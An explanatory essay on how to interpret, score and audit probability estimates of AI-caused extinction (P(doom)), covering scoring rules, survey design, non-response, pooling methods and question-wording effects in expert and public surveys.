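# Can probabilities of AI catastrophe and AI transformation be disciplined and audited?

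## What a probability means for an event that has never happened

Many forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence are stated as probabilities. AI researchers, company executives and professional forecasters have estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and the chance of better outcomes with just as little precedent, such as a doubling of economic growth. The probability of the worst outcomes is usually called P(doom). The term began as jargon among people concerned with AI safety and reached a wide audience in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Questions about P(doom) multiplied within days, according to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026).

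Informed people's estimates of the probability of extinction from AI range from well under 1% to over 50%, and no outcome will show in time which of them was right. The mathematician Gowers (2026) wrote in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not really know how worried he ought to be. Among sceptics, Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, treats the figure as made up, and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that it only sounds scientific.

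### Degrees of belief and frequencies

P(doom) is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that represents how strongly a person expects an event, given what that person knows. A frequency is a count of how often something has happened, such as rain on three days out of ten, and anyone who counts the same records in the same way will get the same figure.

Some theorists have held that probabilities are only frequencies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), the strictest version of that view implies that a coin that is never tossed has no probability of landing heads, and that a coin tossed exactly once has a probability of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. The mathematician Richard von Mises accepted a similar consequence. He held that "probability of death" has no meaning for a single person.

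Human extinction is also a single case. It has never happened, but that would be true in any possible history that still had people to observe it. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) discusses this effect, called the anthropic shadow, which leads people who reason from the historical record to underestimate the probability of catastrophes that would have left no survivors. Humanity's survival so far is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks, and very little of that record comes from years with capable AI systems.

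That leaves degrees of belief, which have to be tied to conduct if 3% and 30% are to mean different things. The traditional tie is a bet. A person's probability for an event is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 3 pence means a probability of 3%. A ticket on the end of the world is of no use to its holder, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that a man in Britain placed such a bet at the solar eclipse of August 1999 and stood to win a million pounds. Philosophers repair the definition by asking which price the person considers fair, whether or not any money changes hands.

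The betting picture does impose one firm requirement, which is that a person's probabilities must never allow a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone gives 3% to extinction by AI this century and 1% to extinction by an engineered pandemic, and thinks the two can't both happen, but gives only 2% to "one or the other". An opponent sells this person the two separate tickets for 3 pence and 1 penny and buys the combined ticket from them for 2 pence. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the person loses 2 pence. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they call probabilities coherent if they never allow one.

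Coherence is a weak standard, because a person can coherently give extinction a probability of 99.9% or one in a billion, and the rules of probability don't determine which is closer to the truth. In the 1920s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey looked for a further standard in habits of judgement. Suppose a person concludes that a toadstool is unwholesome whenever they see that it is yellow. Ramsey thought that their best degree of belief that any given yellow toadstool is unwholesome would in general equal the share of yellow toadstools that are. On this view, a belief about one toadstool can be assessed against the facts about the others. To apply this standard to extinction, we would need to identify other judgements that could play the role of the other toadstools.

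### How to score forecasts that do settle

Forecasters resolve a question by using criteria written in advance to decide whether the event has happened. Organisers of forecasting tournaments have defined extinction as a fall of the human population below 5,000. Hubinger's sentence included a deadline, "within the next decade", which Shendruk quotes correctly, but a few lines later Shendruk restates the claim as a chance of destruction by 2030. If the yearly risk is constant, this change more than doubles the implied risk for each year.

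With enough resolved questions one can look at calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of the events to which a well-calibrated person gives 20%, about one in five happens. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, works through an illustrative record of 64 forecasts:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
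| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

At 75% the match is exact. At 0% it is poor, since two of those eight supposedly impossible events took place.

Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful, because anyone who knows the long-run average can quote it every time and be well calibrated. The Brier score picks up the difference. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. A forecaster who says 70% and then sees rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the day stays dry the score is 0.7² = 0.49. The meteorologist Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tried the score on ten actual forecasts from a period in which it rained three times. The forecaster averaged 0.19, while somebody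 who had said 30% on every occasion would have averaged 0.42. (Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so these figures are double what the modern version gives.)

Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs, and squaring the gap between forecast and outcome achieves this. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 30%. Lower scores are better, and the expected score is 0.21 for saying 30%, 0.25 for saying 50%, and 0.30 for saying 0%, so the forecaster does best by answering honestly. If the gaps were not squared, the forecaster would do best by saying 0%. Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters can expect their best score when they report what they believe.

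The Brier score has a weakness: it can favor a forecaster who says a rare event is impossible over one who recognizes that it can happen but overestimates its probability. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, gives the example of an event that happens one time in ten. A forecaster who always gives it 0% averages 0.10, while one who always gives it 25% averages 0.1125, and lower scores are better. Jewson therefore wanted meteorologists to replace the Brier score with the likelihood or its logarithm.

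The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and scores closer to zero are better. If an event occurs, a forecaster who gave it 1% scores −4.6, one who gave it 0.01% scores −9.2, and one who gave it 0% scores minus infinity. The Brier score barely separates the first two forecasts, at 0.980 and 0.9998. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) therefore recommends the logarithmic score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. The drawback of the logarithmic score is its severity. Kolassa's hypothetical forecaster has a respectable Brier score of 0.199, but two wrong answers out of 64 make the logarithmic score infinitely bad.

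Most of the argument over P(doom) is about whether it is very low or extremely low. The logarithmic score seems suited to this because it can separate such forecasts sharply, but it does so only if the event happens.

### Why waiting does not help

Take two hypothetical forecasters who in 2022 give AI-caused extinction by 2100 a chance of 3% and 0.4%. The figures are close to the medians that titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, reports for specialists and for superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of very accurate forecasts. Assume that each of the two spreads the risk evenly over the 78 years. The chance that ten years pass without extinction is then

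- for the 3% forecaster, 0.97^(10/78) ≈ 0.9961;
- for the 0.4% forecaster, 0.996^(10/78) ≈ 0.9995.

Ten uneventful years affect the choice between the two forecasts only through the ratio of these two numbers, called the likelihood ratio. It is about 0.997, and a ratio of exactly 1 would favour neither forecast. Someone who began undecided, at 50:50, should now favour the lower forecast by 50.1 to 49.9.

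Further quiet years add evidence very slowly. If humanity reaches 2100 intact, the ratio is still 0.974, and the onlooker stands at 50.7 to 49.3. Quiet years would have to continue for about 8,800 years to bring the odds to 20 to 1 against the 3% forecaster's yearly risk. They count slightly more against higher forecasts. If a forecaster gives extinction by 2100 a 50% chance, ten quiet years produce a ratio of about 0.92, which moves the undecided onlooker to roughly 52 to 48. Extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts, though it would be much stronger evidence, favouring the 3% forecaster over the 0.4% one by 7.5 to 1.

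The method is even weaker than this suggests, because it assumes a constant yearly risk. A forecaster who thinks the danger begins only when AI systems are far more capable, perhaps after 2050, expects the quiet decade as confidently as any sceptic does, so its arrival is no evidence against that forecaster's view. Forecasts of catastrophe can also change the outcome. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, point out that taking a threat more seriously may lead people to work harder against it, so a high estimate that everybody heeds may end up looking foolish.

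The same arithmetic applies to other rare events, such as earthquakes. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) gives the difference in logarithmic score between two forecasts when no earthquake occurs, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio above. The paper recommends putting a confidence interval around any such difference and preferring neither forecast when there are too few data. Seismologists can get many outcomes from a single period by dividing a region into cells, often a tenth of a degree across, and forecasting each cell. Extinction can't be divided this way, so each period yields only one outcome.

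Beard and his co-authors consider a case in which the true probability of an asteroid of a certain size striking the Earth is 0.004 a year. A century of records would have a 67% chance of containing no strike, and an analyst who relied on strikes alone would then put the risk too low. Near misses would help, since asteroids that pass close by are evidence about asteroids that hit. It is harder to say what counts as a near miss for AI, so an estimate based on near misses would still depend on the analyst's judgement.

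### What the number is for

If nobody can establish whether 3% or 0.4% is right, how much that matters depends on how the probability is used. Rowe and Beard distinguish three uses, which require different levels of accuracy.

Prediction is the most demanding use of a probability, because the number enters a calculation of costs and benefits and its absolute size matters. Gowers gives the example that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This is correct only if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. That reduction would remove one thirtieth of the risk for the forecaster who puts it at 3%, and a quarter for the one who puts it at 0.4%. For someone who puts the risk at one in a million, it would be impossible, because the reduction is larger than the whole risk.

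Ranking risks by likelihood may be enough to set priorities. An official choosing between work on AI and work on pandemics sometimes needs to know only which catastrophe is likelier, and an error that inflates every estimate tenfold doesn't change the ranking. Coordination requires even less. People who agree on little else may be able to act together if they accept that a risk is above some low threshold, even if they don't agree on its size. Rowe and Beard also class as coordination the use of figures to catch the attention of audiences who insist on a number.

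Figures produced for coordination cause problems when people use them as predictions. Martin Hellman deliberately understated his estimate of the risk of nuclear war because he believed more people would then take it seriously. Nicholas Stern included a much-cited probability of human extinction in his 2006 review of the economics of climate change to supply the highest pure discount rate (the rate at which economists discount future welfare solely because it is in the future) that he thought anyone might justify. Rowe and Beard conclude that neither figure should be treated as an attempt at the truth. When a social media post gives a P(doom) without explanation, readers can't tell whether it was meant as a prediction or for coordination.

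### Discipline, audit and four checks

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard, from supervolcanoes to AI. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least in part on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or analytical argument. Data would not have guaranteed agreement, since two research teams that used the same simple model to estimate the risk of laboratory work on influenza starting a pandemic reached answers more than seven orders of magnitude apart.

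Disciplining a probability means constraining it before anyone gives it, through training, structure, evidence or incentives, and auditing it means having an outsider check it afterwards. The review cites evidence that a few hours of training will teach most people to state their own uncertainty reliably, but notes that few of those who had published opinions on existential risk reported any such training. Auditing is harder when the outcome cannot be observed, but an auditor can still examine four things.

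One check is whether the probability stays the same when the question is reworded. Somebody who gives human extinction by 2100 a 3% chance should give survival to 2100 a 97% chance, and should give the same answer when the question is asked in odds or alongside different examples. Ramsey thought it absurd for a person's choices to depend on how the options are presented. If a small change of wording changes the answer tenfold, much of the number came from the wording. Stability over time is harder to interpret. When researchers asked experts the same questions about sea-level rise two years apart, a changed answer could have meant that the expert was guessing or had learned something.

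The Dutch book requirement also applies to a person's whole set of forecasts, which must be coherent with one another. The chance of extinction by 2050 cannot exceed the chance by 2100. The chance of extinction through superintelligent AI should equal the chance that such AI arrives, multiplied by the chance of extinction if it does. Auditors have to run this check on individuals, because group medians can fail it even when every member passes. Suppose three people put the chance that superintelligence arrives at 90%, 50% and 20%, and the chance that it causes extinction if it arrives at 10%, 50% and 1%. Their overall chances of extinction through superintelligent AI are then 9%, 25% and 0.2%, with a median of 9%, but multiplying the group's other two medians, 50% and 10%, gives 5%.

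The auditor can also check the forecaster's score on related questions that do resolve, such as whether an AI system will pass a given test by next year. This applies Ramsey's proposal, with short-range forecasts as the other toadstools. It is the only one of the four checks that directly compares the forecaster's judgments with events, but the short-range questions may not be related closely enough to the long-range ones. Superforecasters' accuracy fell markedly on questions more than twelve months ahead, and Beard et al. found no obvious way to establish how short-range success bears on long-range success. A poor record on AI questions is a reason for doubt, but a good record is harder to interpret.

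Finally, an outsider should be able to trace the reasoning from the evidence to the number. In an example from the same review, David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risk, asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people, and they tended to dispute that it could ever happen. He challenged them to name a fundamental reason why it was impossible and had them work out what properties such a disease would need. Their answers moved to a reasonable degree of consensus. One specialist still called the event impossible, but now gave the reason that public health measures would always suffice, and a critic can look for evidence against that claim.

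Most of the methods in the review would have let authors lay out their reasoning in this way with little extra effort, but very often they did not. Beard and his co-authors think this is mainly because authors worry about their reputations, since admitting uncertainty makes them look less credible and showing each step lets readers find mistakes.

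## Surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists

The simplest way to get a probability of extinction from AI is to ask many people. AI researchers who answered such a question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. In February 2026, 59 people prominent in AI safety gave a median of 25%, and a month later people arriving for a public lecture at Harvard gave about 50%. Each figure depends on whom the organisers invited, who answered, what they were asked and how the organisers combined the answers.

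### Early polls

In the early 1970s, the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in Britain and the United States. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

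In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a survey to about 550 people in four groups. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Invited | Answered | Mean for "extremely bad" |
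|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 (65%) | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 (10%) | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 18% |

The overall figure of 18% depends heavily on who replied. People from the conferences on artificial general intelligence, a field whose members are committed to building human-level AI, made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who answered, and they gave the highest probabilities. Weighting each group by its number of invitations would give an overall mean of about 12%. Neither weighting is correct, because the four groups together don't represent any particular population. Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to gauge perceptions, not make well-founded predictions.

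Some people refused to answer on principle. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI research who gave a keynote at the first of these conferences, replied that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time because any talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided. His answers would presumably have lowered the average. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show what the rest thought.

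### The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The largest of these surveys, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues for AI research. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 addresses failed, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people responded, a rate of 15%. Earlier rounds in 2016 and 2022 had covered only two of the six venues. A peer-reviewed version with the same title, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

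The team's invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In a pilot, the team offered $50 to 5% of the addresses and no payment to another 5%. Substantially more people responded when offered payment, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes.

To keep the questionnaire that short, the team gave each respondent a random selection of the questions. One question asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who received it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Two other versions went to about 660 people each and produced medians of 5% and 10%. Because the team assigned the versions at random, each subgroup is a random sample of the respondents. With 1,321 answers and a standard deviation of 23 points, the sampling error on the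 mean is little more than one point either way.

About 95% of respondents answered some version of the extinction question, but this design has misled some readers into thinking that most skipped it. Katja Grace, who has led every round, replies to this and other criticisms in the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, her research group.

All respondents also divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, much as in the earlier poll, assuming that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%, with a mean of 9%. Some 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and the median for an extremely good outcome was between 10% and 15% in every subgroup that Grace and colleagues list. Yet 48% of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least that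 to an extremely good one. A researcher's P(doom) alone is therefore a rather poor guide to how much benefit that researcher expects.

Neither question covers extinction alone. Grace included disempowerment because she also cares about futures in which people survive but have no control over what happens. She concedes that respondents may have put only a small part of their 5% on everyone dying, since some mentioned other outcomes in written comments. Reporting 5% in a headline as researchers' "chance of human extinction" would therefore misstate what they were asked to estimate.

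### From many answers to one number

The mean of 16.2% and the median of 5% summarise the same 1,321 answers. A smaller case makes it easier to see how they can differ so much. Suppose three people put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 50%. There are at least three ways of pooling their answers, that is, of combining them into one:

- The mean is (0.1 + 1 + 50) / 3, or about 17%.
- The median is the middle answer, 1%.
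- The geometric mean of odds starts by converting each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), which gives 1/999, 1/99 and 1. The cube root of their product is about 0.0216, and odds of 0.0216 correspond to a probability of about 2.1%.

The mean is the right rule for someone who thinks one of the three people is correct but has no idea which. For that person, there is a one-in-three chance that the true figure is 50%, which alone adds almost 17 points to the mean. The low answers hardly affect the mean, which would still be 17% if the most sceptical of the three had said one in a million instead of 0.1%.

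The median is the middle answer, so one wild answer can't move it far. This is useful when some people mistype or exaggerate for effect, but it also means that honest extreme views count for no more than mild ones on the same side of it. If the third person said 99%, the median would still be 1%.

The geometric mean of odds suits somebody who thinks that all three are judging the same evidence and that each is as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high. It also has the advantage that if new evidence leads everyone to cut their odds to a tenth, the pooled odds fall to a tenth too. With the arithmetic mean, the order of the steps changes the result. Cutting each person's odds and then averaging gives 3.1%, while cutting the odds of the pooled 17% gives 2.0%. But the geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny probabilities. If the sceptic moves from 0.1% to one in a million, the pooled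 probability falls from 2.1% to 0.2%, and a single answer of 0% makes it zero whatever the others think.

Grace would not be surprised if many respondents to the 2023 survey who entered 0% or 1% meant a tiny fraction of a percent. She points out that this would not change the median and would barely change the mean. It would greatly change the geometric mean of odds, but nobody can now recover the exact probabilities those respondents had in mind.

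The median better describes what a typical respondent thinks. Someone calculating expected harm has more reason to use the mean, if they think the respondents who said 50% may be right.

### The people who did not answer

About 85% of the researchers whom Grace's team reached did not take part. A low response rate is normal for a survey of this size. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 online surveys that found a median rate of 26% and led its author to expect about 10% when more than 20,000 people are invited. A later survey of AI researchers, which recruited in a similar way, had a 4% response rate. A low rate does not bias the results if nonrespondents hold much the same views as respondents.

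Grace can almost completely rule out distortion from sceptics abandoning the questionnaire when they saw the extinction questions, because 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. Even if the 5% who dropped out were the least worried, and the least worried 5% of the remainder had skipped the extinction question, the median would still be 5%.

She also has a good reply to the suspicion that activists answered the survey in large numbers. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median on the extinction questions was still 5%. People who have thought so little about a danger are unlikely to have answered a survey to publicise it.

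Other researchers, like Dreyfus, decline because they consider the whole subject foolish. The vague invitation should have reduced their number, but it linked to previous rounds and named the team, so recipients could work out the topic. In 2024 Grace gave people a link to explain why they did not want to take part. Twelve out of tens of thousands used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

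Of the researchers who answered the survey, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The median for everyone invited would drop below 5% if fewer than about 49% of nonrespondents would have said the same. A nine-point gap between respondents and nonrespondents is quite conceivable, so the claim that a typical AI researcher gives at least a 5% chance is less secure than the sample size suggests. For that median to be 0.1% or less, more than half of the nonrespondents would have to put the chance that low, and none of the evidence about them suggests they would.

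The limited evidence on non-response bias comes from public records, which Grace and colleagues used to compare 369 people who responded with 589 who did not. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person invited, women 66%, and authors with at least 1,000 citations 69%. Industry and academia gave the same median on extinction, so the shortage of industry researchers probably had little effect on the overall median. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also slightly under-represented, and their median was 10%, so a balanced sample might have given a slightly higher median. Grace suggests a better test, which is to pay some people much more than $50 and see whether the reluctant ones answer differently.

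An appendix table in the 2024 preprint reports that 71% of the respondents who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. Another table in the same appendix puts that group's median for the same outcome at 5%, so the two figures cannot both be right. The group's figures for extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, 41% and 71%, seem to have been swapped. On the separate extinction questions, the respondents who had thought more did give a higher median, 9% against 5%.

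### Safety leaders, a lecture audience and a Delphi panel

Surveys of people who already care about the danger produce much higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the study of existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees for their probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who allowed their answers to be published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

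The question did not mention AI, so the answers also cover nuclear war and every other cause. Respondents interpreted the question differently. One put extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment much more likely, and added that disempowerment need not be bad. Another did not count futures in which human preferences still mattered, even if humans of the present kind no longer existed.

The Harvard figures come from people who chose to attend a lecture on why AI may kill everyone. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the lecture, and the physicist Greg Kestin moderated and put counterarguments to him. They also ran the survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a questionnaire both before and after the event. Kestin and Soares took the wording from Grace's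 survey, but they told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and offered seven ranges instead of a blank box.

Before the lecture the median answer was 40–60%, and afterwards it was 60–80%. Reporting this as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the midpoints of the ranges, exaggerates how much opinion shifted. The median rose twenty points because it crossed the boundary between two ranges, while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 went up and 6 went down. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject went up, but none of the ten self-described experts did. Newcomers and experts had given similar answers before the lecture, which suggests that the high starting point came from whatever made people attend and had little to do with how much they knew.

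The Delphi method is meant to improve on one-off answers. Experts answer anonymously, see how the rest of the panel answered and why, and can then revise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts this way, in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. It covered 24 kinds of risk from AI. Experts estimated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one.

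The panel's mean probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming that companies and governments carried on as they were. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. It fell to 12% when the panel assumed "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risk, a phrase the researchers deliberately left vague.

These numbers are not directly comparable with a 5% chance of extinction with no deadline, because the panel was judging something far less severe. A forecasting tournament that the researchers cite for comparison defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths. The Delphi panel's threshold was more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or an equivalent harm to something like democracy. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when they found that some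 of the risks already cost more than that every year. The 18 figures also can't be combined into the probability of at least one catastrophe. If the risks were independent and each stood at 10%, that probability would be 85%, but Saeri and colleagues warn that the outcomes are probably correlated and that they never asked for the joint probability.

The panel was also partly self-selected. The researchers could count invitations for two of their four recruitment channels, and 163 of the 826 people invited through those two (20%) took part. The other participants came through professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such volunteers may worry more than experts in general, and that people who rate only the risks they specialise in may worry most about those risks.

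### How much depends on who was asked

| Respondents | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or severe disempowerment through AI, at any time | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023, another version | The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
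| Harvard audience before the lecture, 2026 (Kestin and Soares) | Extinction or severe disempowerment through AI, with companies unimpeded | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| Delphi panel, 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost or similar, from dangerous capabilities by 2030 | not stated | 21.5% |

The Delphi figure describes a different event, so it isn't comparable with the others. The other groups differ more in their medians than in their means. The safety leaders' median is five times that of the researchers who were asked about the next 100 years, but their mean is only 2.4 times as high. The Harvard audience's median is about ten times the researchers', and its mean is about three times theirs. Even in a group whose median answer is 5%, a minority gives very high answers, which raise the mean.

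Some of the remaining gap is due to differences in wording and date. The effect of who was asked is easier to isolate among groups that answered the same question at about the same time. Müller and Bostrom found a fourfold range, from 6% among Greek AI researchers to 24% at the conferences on artificial general intelligence. Within Grace's survey, the subgroup medians for extinction differ by no more than a factor of two. The choice of respondents can probably change a mean by a factor of two to four, which would be enough to explain most of the gap between researchers and safety leaders.

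Mainstream AI researchers have given similar answers over a decade. Müller and Bostrom's two groups of such researchers gave mean probabilities of 6% and 8% to an extremely bad outcome. The mean for a nearly identical option was 9% in the 2023 survey, though it was 14% in 2022. The older poll's overall figure of 18% and the 2023 survey's 5% don't show that researchers became much less worried, because the first is a mean from a mixed group and the second is a median from a mainstream one.

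None of this shows which group is closer to the truth. Safety leaders have spent longer on the question than almost anybody, which ought to improve their answers. But people also enter the field because they are worried, and those who find the arguments weak mostly work on something else. Grace and her co-authors make the same point about the respondents who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines. These respondents' higher figures could come from better understanding or from the concern that made them think about the subject.

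The difference in dates is harder to deal with, because the researchers answered in October 2023 and the other groups answered two years or more later, after a great deal of progress in AI. Grace ran another round in 2024 that could show whether researchers' views have moved. In July 2025, she replied to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) that the results should be out soon, and AI Impacts also describes them as "coming soon". On policy, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, 35% of Grace's respondents had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% had said faster. The two surveys asked different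 questions, and a researcher could favour a slowdown with a P(doom) of either 2% or 50%.

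## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Changing the question can affect estimates far more than changing the respondents. In one sample of the public, it moved the median estimate of the probability of extinction by a factor of 750,000. AI researchers' answers also depend on wording. In late 2025 a research institute corrected a report on its expert panel because the report had presented the answers to one question as answers to another.

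### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 and also put some of its questions to 912 college graduates. Most were from Britain and the United States, according to Bridget Williams. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

A follow-up survey first showed respondents from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming president of the United States. It then asked them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each catastrophe. The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Taken literally, the first survey's 5% makes extinction this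 century 15,000 times as likely as a given person's death by lightning, while the follow-up's 1 in 15 million makes it one fiftieth as likely.

The institute changed two things at once, the format of the answer and the examples that came before it:

| | No examples of rare events | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | not asked |
| 1 in X | not asked | 1 in 15 million |

Only two of the four combinations of format and examples were tested, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from each. The odds question also came later, and answering a second time may have had some effect, though hardly one this large.

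Either change could lower the answers. Most everyday percentages lie between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may pick a number near the bottom of that range. A chance of 1 in 1,000 also sounds larger than 0.1%, though they are equal. The examples may work by anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Those about lightning and presidents show that "very unlikely" can mean one in millions. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), readers proposed a way to test the two explanations separately. One group would see the rare events as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%, and another would answer in odds after seeing only everyday examples, such as 1 in 6 for the roll of a die.

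The graduates' other answers don't support treating the lower figure as what they really believed. Williams reports that their median year for human extinction was 2500. If that is the year by which extinction is as likely as not, and the yearly risk is constant, the chance of extinction by 2100 is about 11%. If the chance by 2100 were 1 in 15 million, extinction would not become as likely as not for about 800 million years. The graduates also gave a median of 9 billion people still to be born. At the present rate of roughly 130 million births a year, humanity would reach that total in the early 2090s, which implies that extinction by 2100 is more likely than not.

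These are group medians, which can be incoherent even if each person's answers are coherent. The institute also did not collect the graduates' reasons. Some graduates may have imagined one particular disaster and given its date, or confused future births with the size of the world's population. Still, most of them probably had no settled probability in mind before they were asked.

The odds format can also mislead readers. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), they can mistake a bigger denominator for a bigger risk and think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. Anyone who made that mistake in the follow-up would have typed a large X for an event they considered likely. The paper recommends giving the same figure in several formats, such as 5% and five people in every hundred.

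### Whether experts are less affected

Tournament participants and AI researchers may be harder to sway. A Forecasting Research Institute staff member, replying in a personal capacity to comments on the institute's announcement, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most of the specialists already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more fluent in probabilities than educated members of the public.

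Katja Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ on the Expert Survey on Progress in AI that a researcher whose real estimate is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%. It is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more, and these can't all be failed attempts to express a minuscule chance. Grace also argues that if seeing other examples of rare events lastingly lowered people's estimates, those who had thought longest about advanced AI would give lower answers than the rest, but in her survey they did not. She knew of no other study that had found so large an effect.

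Her first argument assumes that respondents begin with a number and then round it. The anchoring explanation is that many begin with a feeling, such as "unlikely but not impossible", and look for a number that fits, and 5% fits quite well on a scale from 0 to 100. Thinking longer may not help if people think in percentages and read other people's percentages along the way. The tournament's briefing material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them 5%. The AI specialists' median for extinction through AI by 2100 was 3%, which might reflect the anchor or simply agreement with earlier experts. Superforecasters had the same list and gave 0.38%.

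Grace's point about the high answers is a better defense of the mean than of the median. In the most general version of her 2023 extinction question, 47% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 53% gave less. If everyone in the lower group really meant a tiny fraction of a percent, the median would be tiny too. The mean would still be at least 10.9%, because the lower group contributed at most 5.3 points of the original 16.2%.

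Wording is very unlikely to change experts' answers by a factor of 750,000, but it could plausibly change them by a factor of ten, which would exceed the roughly eightfold gap between the specialists' and the superforecasters' estimates of extinction through AI. After the tournament, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* listed better ways of eliciting low probabilities among the institute's research plans.

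### Years, tasks and occupations

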